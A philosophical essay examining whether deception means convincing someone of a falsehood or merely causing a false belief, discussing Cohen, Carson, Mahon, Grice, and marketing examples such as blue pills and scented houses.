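# Convincing someone of a falsehood and manipulating them into a false belief: where deception begins and ends

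## What does "intentionally causing a false belief" leave open?

Philosophers usually define deceiving another person as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Lying is the best-known way to do this, but people also deceive by faking a limp, packing a suitcase to suggest they are leaving on a trip, or saying something true but misleading. Most people think deceiving others is wrong unless something justifies it, so what counts as deception is partly a moral question.

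In *Manipulation and Deception*, Shlomo Cohen (2018) argued that the usual definition conflates convincing a person of a falsehood with steering them into a false belief without convincing them of anything. Cohen counts the second as manipulation, not deception. If Cohen is right, much of what philosophers have called deception, including some ordinary marketing, is not deception and is usually less wrong than deception. Other philosophers reject the distinction.

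### Deceiving and lying

"Deceive" is a success verb, so someone who tries to plant a false belief and fails has only attempted to deceive. Lying does not require success. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The listener need not believe the statement, and the statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner thinks Gris is with his cousins and says "in the cemetery". Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, since what they came to believe was true.

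Deception also covers more than lying. A lie requires a statement, but an unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring. People can also deceive by saying something true. In a case the same entry discusses, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but Mary also went on a date with him the night before. John will naturally take her to mean that she has not seen him. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it and listeners infer by considering why someone would give that answer to that question. Because Mary's words are true, she has not lied on the traditional definition, but if John believes the false implicature, she has deceived him.

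### The traditional definition and Carson's version

In the encyclopedia's wording, to deceive is "to intentionally cause to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson gave a fuller version in the book *Lying and Deception* (2010). As Cohen quotes it, with the letters changed, S deceives another person T if and only if:

1. S intentionally causes T to believe p, or to persist in believing p;
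2. p is false; and
3. S does not believe that p is true.

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Without it, a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, a character in the encyclopedia entry, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects the talk to be about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers say that Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not the person means to. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes the opposing view, that deception can be unintentional, as the minority view, and names Jonathan Adler, Gary Fuller, and Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan among those who hold it.

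The phrase "or to persist in believing" covers deceivers who maintain a false belief that someone already holds. Suppose a buyer wrongly believes that a roof is sound, and the seller pushes a wardrobe in front of a damp patch. Seeing the patch would have corrected the buyer, so the seller has caused the false belief to persist.

The second clause separates deceiving people from leaving them ignorant. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. If someone hides part of the newspaper so that a housemate never learns of a distant earthquake, the housemate lacks a true belief but need not have acquired a false one. James Mahon would say that this is not deception, while Chisholm and Feehan would call it "negative" deception. The distinction is harder to draw when the other person is entitled to the information. Carson describes a tax adviser who doesn't mention an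 exemption that would save the client a lot of money, and he counts this as deception because the client now falsely believes there is nothing more to save. A review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a fair doubt: the client's expectation of being told does not by itself show that the adviser kept quiet in order to cause a false belief.

The third clause concerns the deceiver's own state of mind, and its wording varies. The version above requires only that S not believe p. A stricter one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also takes from Carson, requires S to know or believe that p is false. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and he turns out to be wrong, he deceives her on the looser wording but not on the stricter one. Carson did not settle on one wording. The book offers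 several pairs of definitions, which differ on this point and on whether the deceiver may cause the belief by any means or must do so through evidence they supply (a restriction meant for cases such as brain surgery). Cohen's argument does not depend on Michael's case, and Cohen uses "false belief" as shorthand for a belief that is false and that the person causing it takes to be false, as this report does from here on.

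The version Cohen quotes requires S to cause the other person's false belief intentionally, but it doesn't restrict how S does so.

### Manipulation

The most common rival description for some of those routes is "manipulation". *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the word's first recorded English use for controlling other people psychologically to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics people ordinarily call manipulative, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure, and making a person doubt their own judgment. It is not obvious what these have in common.

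One common description of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. This fits guilt trips, which are not quite threats or arguments. But it also fits smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service, or dressing smartly for a job interview, and Cohen points out that people do not normally call these manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs raise the same problem. In the 2018 paper, Cohen also objects that emotion and circumstance affect what strikes anyone as a good reason, so purely rational persuasion may hardly exist outside fields such as logic and mathematics. Cohen adds that people can use rational argument itself to manipulate, in which case manipulation and rational persuasion are not mutually exclusive.

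The other description defines manipulation by its effect on the target's judgment. Cohen's preferred wording in 2018 is that manipulation is "intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgment". Many writers similarly say that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason. This description has an advantage over the first, since a smile need not make the clerk judge anything badly. Nagging is harder for it to handle, because a parent who finally buys the phone to get some peace knows exactly what the teenager is doing and may be making a sensible trade. The description also depends on what counts as good judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation observes that "reason" may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among other things, and that accounts of this kind are hard to assess until their defenders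 say which they mean.

Cohen has since stopped looking for a definition. The book to which *An Elusive Concept* belongs treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble the clear cases to varying degrees but share no single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. This weakens the 2018 argument less than one might expect, because that argument depends more on there being some clear cases of manipulation than on a sharp boundary around them.

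In one such case, Paul works on Mary's emotions to make her like him, and she picks up some false beliefs that he never intended. Cohen uses this to show that manipulation can cause false beliefs without being deception. Anyone who thinks deception must be intentional has to agree, but the result is modest, because only Paul's lack of intention keeps the case from being deception. The real dispute is over cases where the manipulator does intend the false belief. Under the traditional definition, these are deception regardless of how the manipulator caused the belief.

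### Convincing and causing

Cohen starts from two characterizations, both of which sound right at first:

- A: To deceive is to intentionally convince another person of a falsehood.
- B: To deceive is to intentionally cause another person to have a false belief.

Definition A describes deception as convincing someone of a falsehood, and definition B describes it as intentionally causing a false belief. B appears regularly in the literature, and Carson gives almost the same wording as a rough account of deception in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*. Cohen argues that B conceals an ambiguity between convincing people of a falsehood and merely manipulating them into a false belief, and that only convincing them is deception. Cohen therefore considers B too broad and would narrow it to match A. Cohen does not offer A as a finished definition, but claims that any finished definition will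 need a clause that excludes mere manipulation, as "convincing" does in A.

Writers can easily switch from one wording to the other without noticing. In *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, Wehofsits (2023) first says that a deceiver "convinces another person" of something the deceiver does not believe. She then says, "More precisely", that the deceiver causes the other person to adopt or maintain a belief by means of evidence the deceiver thinks is fake or insufficient. So Wehofsits treats "cause", with a condition about evidence attached, as the exact term and "convince" as the loose one, while Cohen thinks the reverse.

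An invented example shows how much B covers. A seller knows that a house is worth 300,000 but wants a buyer to believe it is worth 350,000. The seller can produce this belief in at least five ways.

- The seller slips a drug into the buyer's coffee. It acts directly on the brain and leaves the buyer sure that the house is worth 350,000.
- The seller makes the rooms smell of oranges. The buyer feels at home, likes everything a little more than usual, and arrives at 350,000 without the seller having said a word about the price.
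- The seller remarks, truthfully, that two houses in the street sold for more than 350,000 last year, and does not mention the six similar ones that sold for less than 300,000.
- The seller says that a surveyor valued the house at 350,000 last month. There was no surveyor, but the buyer takes the seller's word for it.
- The seller announces that a foreign king came by yesterday and offered 350,000 in cash. The buyer finds this ridiculous and does not believe it on the seller's say-so. Then the buyer reflects that the seller's lawyer is sitting in the room, that nobody would dare to invent such a thing in front of a lawyer, and that it must therefore be true. The seller had planned on exactly this train of thought.

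All five cases are alike under B. In each, the seller intentionally causes the buyer to hold a belief that the seller knows is false, so by the causing definition the seller deceives the buyer every time.

The cases are harder to settle under A. The invented surveyor is a plain case of convincing someone of a falsehood. The others depend on whether the seller put a falsehood to the buyer, and whether the buyer came to believe the house was worth 350,000 by accepting that falsehood. It is unclear, for example, whether the seller who mentioned two sales out of eight was in effect telling the buyer that those prices were typical. The king's offer was a falsehood and the buyer came to believe it, but the buyer believed it because of the thought about the lawyer, not because the seller said it.

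B is a general description that covers several processes, rather than a term with two meanings like "bank", so "ambiguity" is perhaps not quite the word for what is wrong with it, if anything is. Such generality need not be a fault. "Kill" covers both poisoning and stabbing, and nobody thinks the word needs narrowing. A defender of B can agree that the drug, the smell and the lie work in different ways and still call all of them deception. Cohen grants that this position contains no logical error. The objection is that it does not fit how people use the word "deception" and hides a morally important difference in mechanism.

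Carson starts from nearly the opposite position. In passages quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson accepts that no definition will fit everyone's linguistic intuitions about every case, and says the "morally salient feature" of deception is that the deceiver intentionally causes others to have false beliefs. If so, the five sellers are alike in the respect that matters most, and appealing to what people ordinarily call deception does little to distinguish them. Cohen has to show that how the buyer came to the false belief matters too.

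## Why is a belief implanted by surgery or drugs not a deception?

Under the causing definition, the seller who slips a drug into the buyer's coffee deceives the buyer about what the house is worth. Many philosophers would deny this. Such cases are among the oldest counterexamples to the definition, and they led several philosophers to add a requirement about evidence long before Cohen's paper.

### Vampires in England

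In the usual example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying and deception, Andrew intentionally gets Ben to believe, falsely, that there are vampires in England. He can do this in several ways.

- Andrew operates on Ben's brain, gives him an electric shock or drugs him, and Ben comes round believing in the vampires. The usual verdict is that Andrew has not deceived him.
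- Andrew gets Ben to read someone else's book, which purports to demonstrate that there are vampires in England, and Ben believes it. The entry's verdict is again that Andrew has not deceived him.
- Andrew writes such a book himself, and Ben reads it and believes it. Now Andrew has deceived him.

By the causing definition, Andrew deceives Ben in every case. The entry's verdicts rest on what this report calls the evidence condition: the deceived person must form the false belief on the basis of evidence that the deceiver brought about. An operation gives Ben no evidence, and someone else's book gives him bad evidence that Andrew did not bring about.

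Implanting a belief by surgery or drugs can involve a separate deception. Someone who drugs a person's coffee usually deceives them about the coffee, and a surgeon who promises to take out Ben's tonsils and then alters his beliefs has deceived him about the operation. If the implanted belief is that vampires exist, neither of these is a deception about vampires. Surgery is easier to judge in a case without such deceptions. Suppose Ben finds England dull and asks Andrew, a neurosurgeon, to make him believe in vampires and forget that he asked. Andrew explains the procedure, Ben signs the consent form, and he wakes up convinced that vampires exist. Andrew has intentionally caused a false belief, but it is hard to see how he has tricked anyone.

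Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, a paper on disinformation, goes further and suggests that a neurosurgeon who causes false beliefs by physically manipulating a patient's brain does not even mislead the patient. Since "mislead" usually covers accidents too, this would mean that the surgeon's act lacks something that is present even when one person misleads another by accident.

Someone who wants to keep the causing definition, as Vladimir Krstić does, could reply that brain surgery is just a rare way of deceiving people, and that calling it deception perhaps sounds odd only because assault is the more urgent complaint. I don't think much of this reply holds up when we compare the surgery with ordinary crime. A mugger who pretends to have a gun has deceived the victim, and people readily say so even though he also committed a mugging. The reply also fails for the operation Ben asked for,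 which was not an assault.

### From Linsky to Mahon

James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, traces the evidence condition to Leonard Linsky's article *Deception* (1963), Gary Fuller's *Other-Deception* (1976), an essay on self-deception by Frederick Schmitt (1988) and Annette Barnes's book *Seeing Through Self-Deception* (1997). Fuller thought people could deceive others inadvertently, while Linsky and Barnes thought deceiving had to be intentional, so the evidence condition does not depend on either view of intention.

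Mahon (2007), in *A Definition of Deceiving*, considered six definitions, including Linsky's and Fuller's, and rejected them all in favour of a modified version of Fuller's. On Mahon's definition, one person deceives another if and only if:

1. the deceiver intentionally causes the other person to have a false belief, or to continue to have one;
2. the deceiver knows or truly believes that the belief is false;
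3. the deceiver causes the belief, or keeps it going, by bringing about evidence; and
4. the other person has the belief, or continues to have it, on the basis of that evidence.

The first two clauses amount to a strict version of the causing definition. The other two make up the evidence condition.

Barnes described a case that is a problem for the clause about the deceiver's knowledge. A reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce puts a fake rabbit there too, to guarantee that Evelyn will think she sees a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce cannot tell which rabbit Evelyn means, so she does not believe that Evelyn is wrong, yet she seems to have deceived her. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mahon suggests that Alyce lacks only the belief that she has deceived Evelyn. This does not help much,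 since Alyce doubts that the trick worked only because she is unsure whether Evelyn's belief is false. Carson's looser wording fits the case better, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe what the deceived person comes to believe. Either wording is compatible with the evidence condition, since the fake rabbit is evidence that Alyce brought about.

### Causing a belief and giving someone a basis for it

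The words "on the basis of" are central to Mahon's definition. A cause of a belief is anything that helps produce it, such as a drug or a blow to the head, while a basis is something the believer treats as a reason for the belief. After the operation, the surgeon's electrode causes Ben's belief in vampires, but Ben does not treat the electrode as a reason to believe in them and may not know it exists. Andrew's book also causes the belief, but by giving Ben what he takes to be reasons, such as reported sightings and old parish records.

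Even evidence can cause a belief without being its basis. Suppose Andrew writes the book and drops a heavy copy on Ben's head, knowing that, by a neurological fluke, the blow will make Ben believe in vampires. Andrew has brought about evidence, and the evidence has caused the belief, but Ben's belief is not based on it because he has not read the book. Without the fourth clause, Mahon's definition would arguably count this as deception.

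The reason people give for a belief is not always its basis. After the operation, Ben might explain his belief by citing a documentary he saw as a child. If the documentary played no part in producing the belief, it is a justification he found afterwards. Cohen uses "direct cause" for whatever a listener takes to justify a belief, but Ben's example shows that a direct cause must also have helped to produce the belief.

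Wehofsits draws the contrast in terms of agency, meaning a person's capacity to weigh things up and form beliefs for reasons. A deceiver works indirectly, through evidence, whereas neural manipulation can bypass the other person's agency. This explains why surgery seems so unlike a hoax. The victim of a hoax draws the false conclusion and could in principle have examined the evidence and refused to draw it, but Ben had no such opportunity during his surgery.

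But an operation could instead give Ben a vivid false memory of meeting a vampire in Whitby, from which he concludes that there are vampires in England. If an apparent memory counts as evidence, Andrew has brought about evidence and Ben has based his belief on it, so this is a deception under Mahon's definition. A drug that makes Ben hallucinate a vampire at the window raises the same issue, because for Ben the experience is much like seeing Andrew there in a cape and false teeth. Mahon's definition therefore excludes the original operation because it gives Ben nothing to base his belief on, not because it is surgery.

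### Does it matter who made the evidence?

The surgery case supports the requirement that the victim base the belief on evidence, but not the further requirement that the deceiver bring about that evidence. Mahon's definition relies on the case of someone else's book to support the second requirement, and the usual verdict on that case is much less secure.

Andrew knows that the book is rubbish and that Ben will believe it. Ben forms the same belief, for the same reasons, as he would have if Andrew had written the book himself. One can defend the verdict by saying that Andrew merely directed Ben to existing evidence, which Ben was free to assess, and that if anyone deceived Ben, it was the book's author. However, most ways of getting someone to read a book do more than this. If Andrew recommends the book, or hands it over when Ben asks whether vampires exist, he vouches for it and so creates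 new evidence himself. The verdict is most plausible if Andrew makes no recommendation and just leaves the book in a holiday cottage where Ben will be stuck for a wet week.

Even this version is doubtful, because it is unclear what "bringing about evidence" covers. Someone who plants a rival's glove at a crime scene did not make the glove, but surely deceives the detectives who find it. The detectives rely on the glove's being at the scene, and the planter brought that about. Andrew likewise brought it about that the book was in the cottage. The glove is misleading only because someone moved it, while the book would be just as misleading on any other shelf, but it is hard to see why this difference should settle whether Ben has been deceived.

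Wehofsits's version of the condition avoids the problem. It requires the deceiver to provide evidence that the deceiver believes to be fake or insufficient, and a person can provide evidence without having made it. Andrew meets this requirement if he hands Ben the book knowing how poor it is, but a surgeon who implants a belief directly does not. This wording seems better because it keeps the reason for excluding surgery without making deception depend on who wrote the book. Don Fallis later defined deception in terms of evidence in *Deceiving versus manipulating*.

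### Hypnosis and the credulity drug

Hypnosis is harder to classify than surgery because it usually works through words. A hypnotist tells Ben that there are vampires in England, and Ben believes it. If Ben believes it because he trusts what the hypnotist tells him, the statement is his evidence, and the hypnotist has deceived him. If the words merely trigger a change in Ben's mind, they cause the belief without being his evidence for it, and the case is like surgery. Some psychologists explain hypnosis by ordinary influences such as expectation, while others think it changes how the mind processes information. Classifying Ben's case under the evidence condition requires knowing whether he treated the words as evidence, and the answer may differ from one subject to another.

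Suppose Andrew gives Ben a drug that makes him credulous, and then tells him that there are vampires in England. The drug alone would not have given Ben this belief, and he would not have believed the lie without the drug. Ben believes in vampires on the basis of Andrew's statement, so Andrew has deceived him under Mahon's definition. This seems right, because a swindler who buys the victim several drinks before lying about an investment still deceives the victim.

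The case is less clear if a stronger dose leaves Ben believing any sentence he hears, even one spoken by a parrot or overheard from a play. He no longer treats Andrew's statement as a reason to believe anything, because it makes no difference to him who is speaking or why. The words now act on him much as the electrode did. Somewhere between the drinks and this drug, Ben stops treating what people tell him as a reason for belief, and Mahon's definition doesn't specify exactly when. This is not a serious objection to the definition, because the change in Ben is also gradual.

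### Engaging someone's judgment

Cohen agrees that brain stimulation is not deception, and holds that deception must work through communication that engages the victim's judgment. But Cohen calls the requirement not to bypass a person's agency "necessary but not sufficient". It excludes the surgeon and the seller who drugs the coffee, but not the vast majority of manipulations that cause false beliefs, which in Cohen's view do not bypass judgment.

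A seller who makes the rooms smell of oranges, for example, influences the buyer's judgment without bypassing it. If philosophers amended the causing definition only to exclude cases that bypass judgment, the smell would still count as deception, along with the lie about the surveyor. Cohen thinks that counting the smell as deception is a mistake, and that what matters is how the seller engaged the buyer's judgment. This criticism applies less to Mahon's full definition than to the bare requirement that judgment be engaged, because a buyer would hardly cite the smell of oranges as evidence of what a house is worth, though the buyer might cite how pleasant the house felt.

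## Can a colour or a smell deceive?

Cohen defends the verdict on scented houses with two marketing examples, Pill and Scent. In both, a seller intentionally gives customers a false belief without telling them anything false. Both are deception under the causing definition.

### The blue pill

People tend to associate blue, more than orange, with tranquillity. In Pill, a pharmaceutical company knows this and makes its tranquilizers blue, while a rival's are orange. The blue makes customers think of calm, and they come to believe that the blue pills are more potent. They are wrong, because both pills contain the same active ingredient, and the company wanted them to make this mistake.

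Cohen denies that the company has deceived anyone. Pills must have some colour, and there are "neither 'truthful' nor 'untruthful' colours to pills", so choosing blue breaks no standard of truthfulness. The company has still manipulated its customers, because it exploited a bias in their judgment, though without bypassing that judgment.

On Cohen's view, the company does not deceive customers merely by hiding why it chose blue. Cohen accepts that people can deceive others about their own state of mind. Someone who confidently gives directions without knowing the way misleads the listener about whether the speaker knows them to be right. That state of mind matters, Cohen argues, because it bears on whether the listener can rely on the directions. A colour is neither true nor false, so the company cannot be ignorant of its truth or careless about it. The company hides only its motive, and being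 truthful does not generally require people to reveal their motives. Cohen allows for exceptions. If a pharmacist asks why the pills are blue and the company falsely replies that blue dye was cheapest, it has told an ordinary lie.

Cohen also points out that a pill's size, its brand name, the design of the box and the wording of the leaflet can all influence customers in the same way, and that explaining every such choice would be absurdly tedious. This shows that companies need not disclose everything, but not that hiding a particular motive never deceives. A better reply is that hiding the motive would at most deceive customers about why the pills are blue, while the false belief in the example is about how strong they are.

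### The pine-scented house

A seller who wants more than the market price for a house makes it smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. This case is much like the earlier example of the rooms that smell of oranges.

Cohen says the seller would have deceived the buyers by hiding a defect or answering their questions falsely, but did neither. The buyers saw the house as it is. They can keep it smelling of pine after they move in, and then they get exactly what they saw and smelled.

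That last point makes it less clear that the buyers' belief is false. If pine scent reliably raises offers, the new owners can use it too when they sell, so a high estimate of the house's resale price might be about right. Cohen can stipulate that the belief is false, but the example needs a more specific belief, such as that the house would fetch this price without the scent.

### No message, and a disturbed judgment

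Cohen's main argument is that the colour and the scent do not convey a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Statements do, and so do many wordless acts. If a customer asks whether a jacket is real leather and the shop assistant nods, the nod conveys that it is. Cohen calls such acts "propositional in an extended sense", because people share practices and conventions about what a gesture probably means in a given context. Observers infer a proposition from the gesture, and if they believe it and it is false, the person who gestured has convinced them of a falsehood.

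A nod can express a proposition, but Cohen thinks we cannot say that the colour blue expresses the proposition "our pills are more potent than the competitor's", even if it may remind customers of calm. If the colour conveys no message, it conveys no false message. Someone might answer that the pill conveys the proposition that it is blue. Cohen replies that this proposition is true and is not what the customers falsely believe.

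The other part of the argument is that people can reach a false conclusion either because they have bad information or because they handle good information badly. Cohen calls the information the "content" of judgment and the way judgment works its "form". A seller who invents a surveyor's valuation corrupts the content, so even a buyer who reasons well may overvalue the house. The smell of pine adds no false information about the house. On Cohen's account, it is manipulation because it interferes with form by making buyers judge less well.

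This contrast suits the scent better than the pill. A pleasant smell could put buyers in a good mood and so affect how they judge the rest of the house. The pill's blue colour is something customers base their judgment on. The company gives them something it knows they will reason from badly, but it does not change how they reason. Cohen describes interference with form as interference with the "standard functioning" of judgment. If "standard" means what people usually do, then associating blue with calm is standard. If it means reasoning well, then a person who believes a ridiculous lie also falls short of the standard, yet the liar has surely deceived them.

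Cohen adds that Pill and Scent could not be legitimate marketing if they were deceptions, but this argument will persuade only those who already think both are legitimate.

### What the studies of colour and scent measured

Cohen cites a published study for each example. The one for the pill is *Effect of colour of drugs* (de Craen, Roos and colleagues, 1996), a review of twelve earlier studies. Six of these were about how people expected drugs of different colours to act, and six were trials of whether colour changed a drug's effect.

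The studies of expectations support part of the example. People associated red, yellow and orange with stimulants, and blue and green with tranquilizers. More recently, *Understanding Color Associations and Their Effects on Expectations of Drugs' Efficacies* (Amawi and Murdoch, 2022) reported surveys in which people also associated blue with calmness and serenity. But expecting a blue pill to be calming is different from believing that a blue tranquilizer is stronger than an orange one. In one study in the review, participants did judge strength, and they saw red and black capsules as strong and white ones as weak.

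Another difficulty is that some of the trials suggest the customers might be right. In one, 96 patients awaiting surgery took a sleeping drug on one night and a placebo on another, in capsules that were either blue or orange. De Craen and colleagues report that patients on blue capsules fell asleep after 103 minutes on average, against 135 for orange, and slept for 379 minutes, against 346. In another, 56 medical students were told to expect a sedative or a stimulant, then took a blue or a pink placebo. Of those on blue, 72% felt more drowsy, compared with 37% of those on pink.

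If blue makes a tranquilizer work better, customers who expect more calm from the blue pill are right, and the company has not deceived them about that under any definition of deception. They would be wrong only if they thought the blue pill contained a stronger drug. But the evidence for such an effect is weak. De Craen and colleagues found no consistent trend across the trials, whose quality varied. In one trial, patients took orange and blue placebos that they believed were tranquilizers. Of the 54 women with a preference, 33 chose blue, but 26 of the 42 men chose orange. A later critique, *Placebos in clinical care*, criticizes researchers for often just asking healthy people which pill they think would work best, sometimes without naming an illness.

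That design is poor evidence about medicine, but it is more relevant to Pill, since the example is about what customers believe. *Colour of Medicines and Children's Acceptability?* reviews the most direct evidence, two surveys of children aged 10 to 14 in Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half the children in one survey knew that a medicine's colour has nothing to do with how well it works, but only 38% did in the other. So some people do seem to believe that colour and efficacy are linked in general, but these surveys did not test whether a company could use colour to make customers think its pills are stronger than a rival's.

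The study cited for Scent is further from the example, because it used orange in a shop rather than pine in a house. In *The Power of Simplicity*, Herrmann, Zidansek and colleagues (2013) tested whether simple scents affect shoppers more than complex ones. According to Washington State University, where one of the researchers was dean of business, they observed more than 400 customers in a Swiss home-decoration store over 18 weekdays. On different days the air smelled of orange, of a blend of orange, basil and green tea, or of nothing in particular. The roughly 100 customers exposed to the plain orange scent spent about 20% more on average and bought more items. First Nerve's *Exactly How Does Scent Encourage Shopping?* (2012) puts the difference at about ten Swiss francs and notes that the two scents were equally pleasant and most shoppers were unaware of them.

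A customer can buy more items without holding a false belief, since someone who buys an extra candle may know exactly what it is and what it costs. Herrmann and colleagues explained the result by "processing fluency", the ease with which people process something they perceive. In their laboratory experiments, students solved more word puzzles, and solved them faster, with the simple scent in the air. This is an odd result to cite for manipulation that works by compromising good judgment, because the study offers no evidence that the scent made anyone judge worse. It does not show that Cohen is wrong about pine, however, since solving word puzzles is not the same as valuing a house.

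Related studies have measured how much shoppers like a scented store, but they don't show that anyone overestimated what the goods were worth. Haberland (2010), in *The Power of Scent*, presented an earlier manuscript by an overlapping group of researchers. In one of its field experiments, 220 shoppers visited a store with a simple scent, a complex scent or no added scent, and rated how pleasant and attractive it was. Those who smelled the simple scent again spent the most, and the researchers attributed the effects of scent to shoppers' feelings. Leenders, Smidts and El-Haji diffused a melon scent through a large supermarket at three strengths. At the highest strength, shoppers rated the store better and stayed longer, and sales rose. Mood explained much of the improvement in ratings.

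Cohen anticipates the objection that such influences may not work through beliefs, and replies that it is enough if some do. That reply is fair for a conceptual argument, since Pill and Scent need only be possible. But Cohen also says that such misleading manipulation is ubiquitous, and these studies do not support that. If a scent only makes people like a shop or spend more, it is not deception even on the causing definition, so there is nothing for Cohen's narrower definition to exclude.

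### Kant's suitcase and Grice's handkerchief

Cohen also has to explain why some wordless acts do deceive. In a well-known example from Immanuel Kant's lectures on ethics, someone packs a suitcase in plain view so that onlookers will think the packer is leaving on a journey. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the packer is trying to catch a thief. Almost everyone agrees that the packer deceives the thief who believes the journey is real. Mahon (2003) warns in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* that Kant lectured from another philosopher's textbooks and was not necessarily giving his own views, but the example does not depend on Kant's authority.

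Cohen agrees, and says that packing the suitcase "imitates" language. People commonly understand packing to convey "I am about to go on a journey", and know that others do too. Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes the packed bag as a natural sign, which indicates a fact because the two usually go together, as smoke indicates fire. He contrasts it with conventional signs such as a wedding ring or a police uniform, which indicate something only by custom. Mahon's classification seems better, because people would pack before journeys even if nobody ever watched them.

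In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. His example of natural meaning was "Those spots mean measles". If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. His example of nonnatural meaning was "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". The rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are plenty of seats. Only nonnatural meaning resembles what people mean by their words.

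One of Grice's examples closely resembles the suitcase case. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and many onlookers would conclude from the coat that the wearer is going to one. Grice thought it obvious that putting on the coat does not mean, in the nonnatural sense, that the wearer is going to a dance. If he is right, packing a suitcase does not mean that the packer is going on a journey either.

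Grice then asked what nonnatural meaning requires. Intending to produce a belief is not enough. Someone might leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to make the detective think B did it, but neither the handkerchief nor the act of leaving it there means that B is the murderer. It is also not enough for the audience to recognise the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends this. But he has not told her that John is dead, because the head would convince her even if she did not recognise his intention.

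Grice used the example of a photograph and a drawing to distinguish telling people something from merely "getting someone to think" it. A man who sees a photograph of his wife in a compromising situation with someone else will be suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him, and not just doodling. So, for Grice, to mean something is roughly to intend to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

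The packer and the person who plants the handkerchief only get someone to think something, and both tricks fail if the victim recognises the intention. A thief who realises that the owner is packing for him to see will stay away, and a detective who realises that somebody left the handkerchief for him to find will no longer treat it as a reason to suspect B. Yet framing B is as clear a case of deception as any lie.

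Grice's argument helps Cohen with the pill. Grice rejected the theory that a sign's meaning is, roughly, its tendency to produce some attitude in an audience through conditioning. If he was right, the fact that blue makes people think of calm does not show that blue means calm, let alone "more potent". But on Grice's account the suitcase and the handkerchief do not mean anything either, so Cohen needs a sense of "propositional" that is wider than Grice's notion of meaning but still excludes the pill.

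### How far the extended sense can stretch

Suppose an act conveys a proposition only if a convention gives it that meaning. Then the nod and the wedding ring convey propositions, but the handkerchief does not, because no convention covers handkerchiefs at murder scenes. Since Cohen holds that deception requires communicating a falsehood, it would follow that whoever framed B did not deceive the detective, which is very hard to accept.

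Cohen's wording allows a looser reading, because it refers to what people "probabilistically" take gestures to mean. Perhaps an act conveys a proposition whenever people in that context would take it to indicate some fact. The detective takes the handkerchief to indicate that B was there, and the thief takes the packing to indicate an empty house. Customers who merely find blue soothing do not take it to indicate anything about the drug. This reading gives the verdicts Cohen wants in all three cases.

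The planted handkerchief also undermines one of Cohen's arguments. Cohen says that Pill and Scent "cannot possibly" be deceptions because the colour and the scent have no truth value, but a handkerchief has no truth value either. The detective, like the house buyer, saw exactly what was there. The handkerchief is deceptive because the detective draws a conclusion from it that would normally be reasonable, and the person who planted it has made that conclusion false.

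Customers can draw conclusions from colours too. De Craen and colleagues examined 49 drugs sold in the Netherlands and found that sedatives, sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs were more likely than antidepressants to be green, blue or purple. Someone who has noticed this pattern could reasonably infer that a blue pill is a sedative, and in Pill they would be right. But if a company dyes caffeine tablets blue so that anxious people will buy them for their nerves, the colour works much as the suitcase does. It usually goes with one kind of drug, and the company uses it to suggest, falsely, that the tablets are of that kind.

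The original pill could deceive some customers in the same way. Suppose one customer finds the blue pills more appealing and ends up thinking they are stronger, while another reasons that manufacturers probably reserve blue for their strongest tranquilizers. If the company was counting on this reasoning, it seems to have deceived the second customer. The same pill would then manipulate one customer and deceive the other. That could be right, since a hypnotist's words may also affect two people differently. But it means we can't decide whether the pill deceives just by noting that it carries no message. We also have to know how the customer interpreted the colour, which is close to asking whether the customer treated it as evidence.

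The contrast between form and content fits these examples better. A careful detective might well suspect B, and a careful thief might well expect the house to be empty, because both have misleading information. A careful customer would not infer from the colour alone that one tranquilizer is stronger than another. This gives Cohen a reason to separate the pill from the suitcase without claiming that packing is a kind of language. But someone who believes a ridiculous lie reasons badly and is still deceived, so careful reasoning cannot be the whole test.

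A small change to Scent shows how much depends on what the victim infers. Suppose the house has damp and the pine covers the smell. Cohen says that concealing a defect would be deception, and that seems right. But pine expresses no proposition in either a damp house or a dry one. Buyers reasonably take the absence of a musty smell as a sign that a house is dry, and in the damp house the seller has made that sign misleading. Cohen could say that a fresh-smelling house conveys "there is no damp here" in the extended sense. In that case a smell can deceive, and the seller in the original example avoids deceiving the buyers only if the smell of pine does not lead them to a false conclusion about the house.

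## Can someone be deceived by nothing but the truth?

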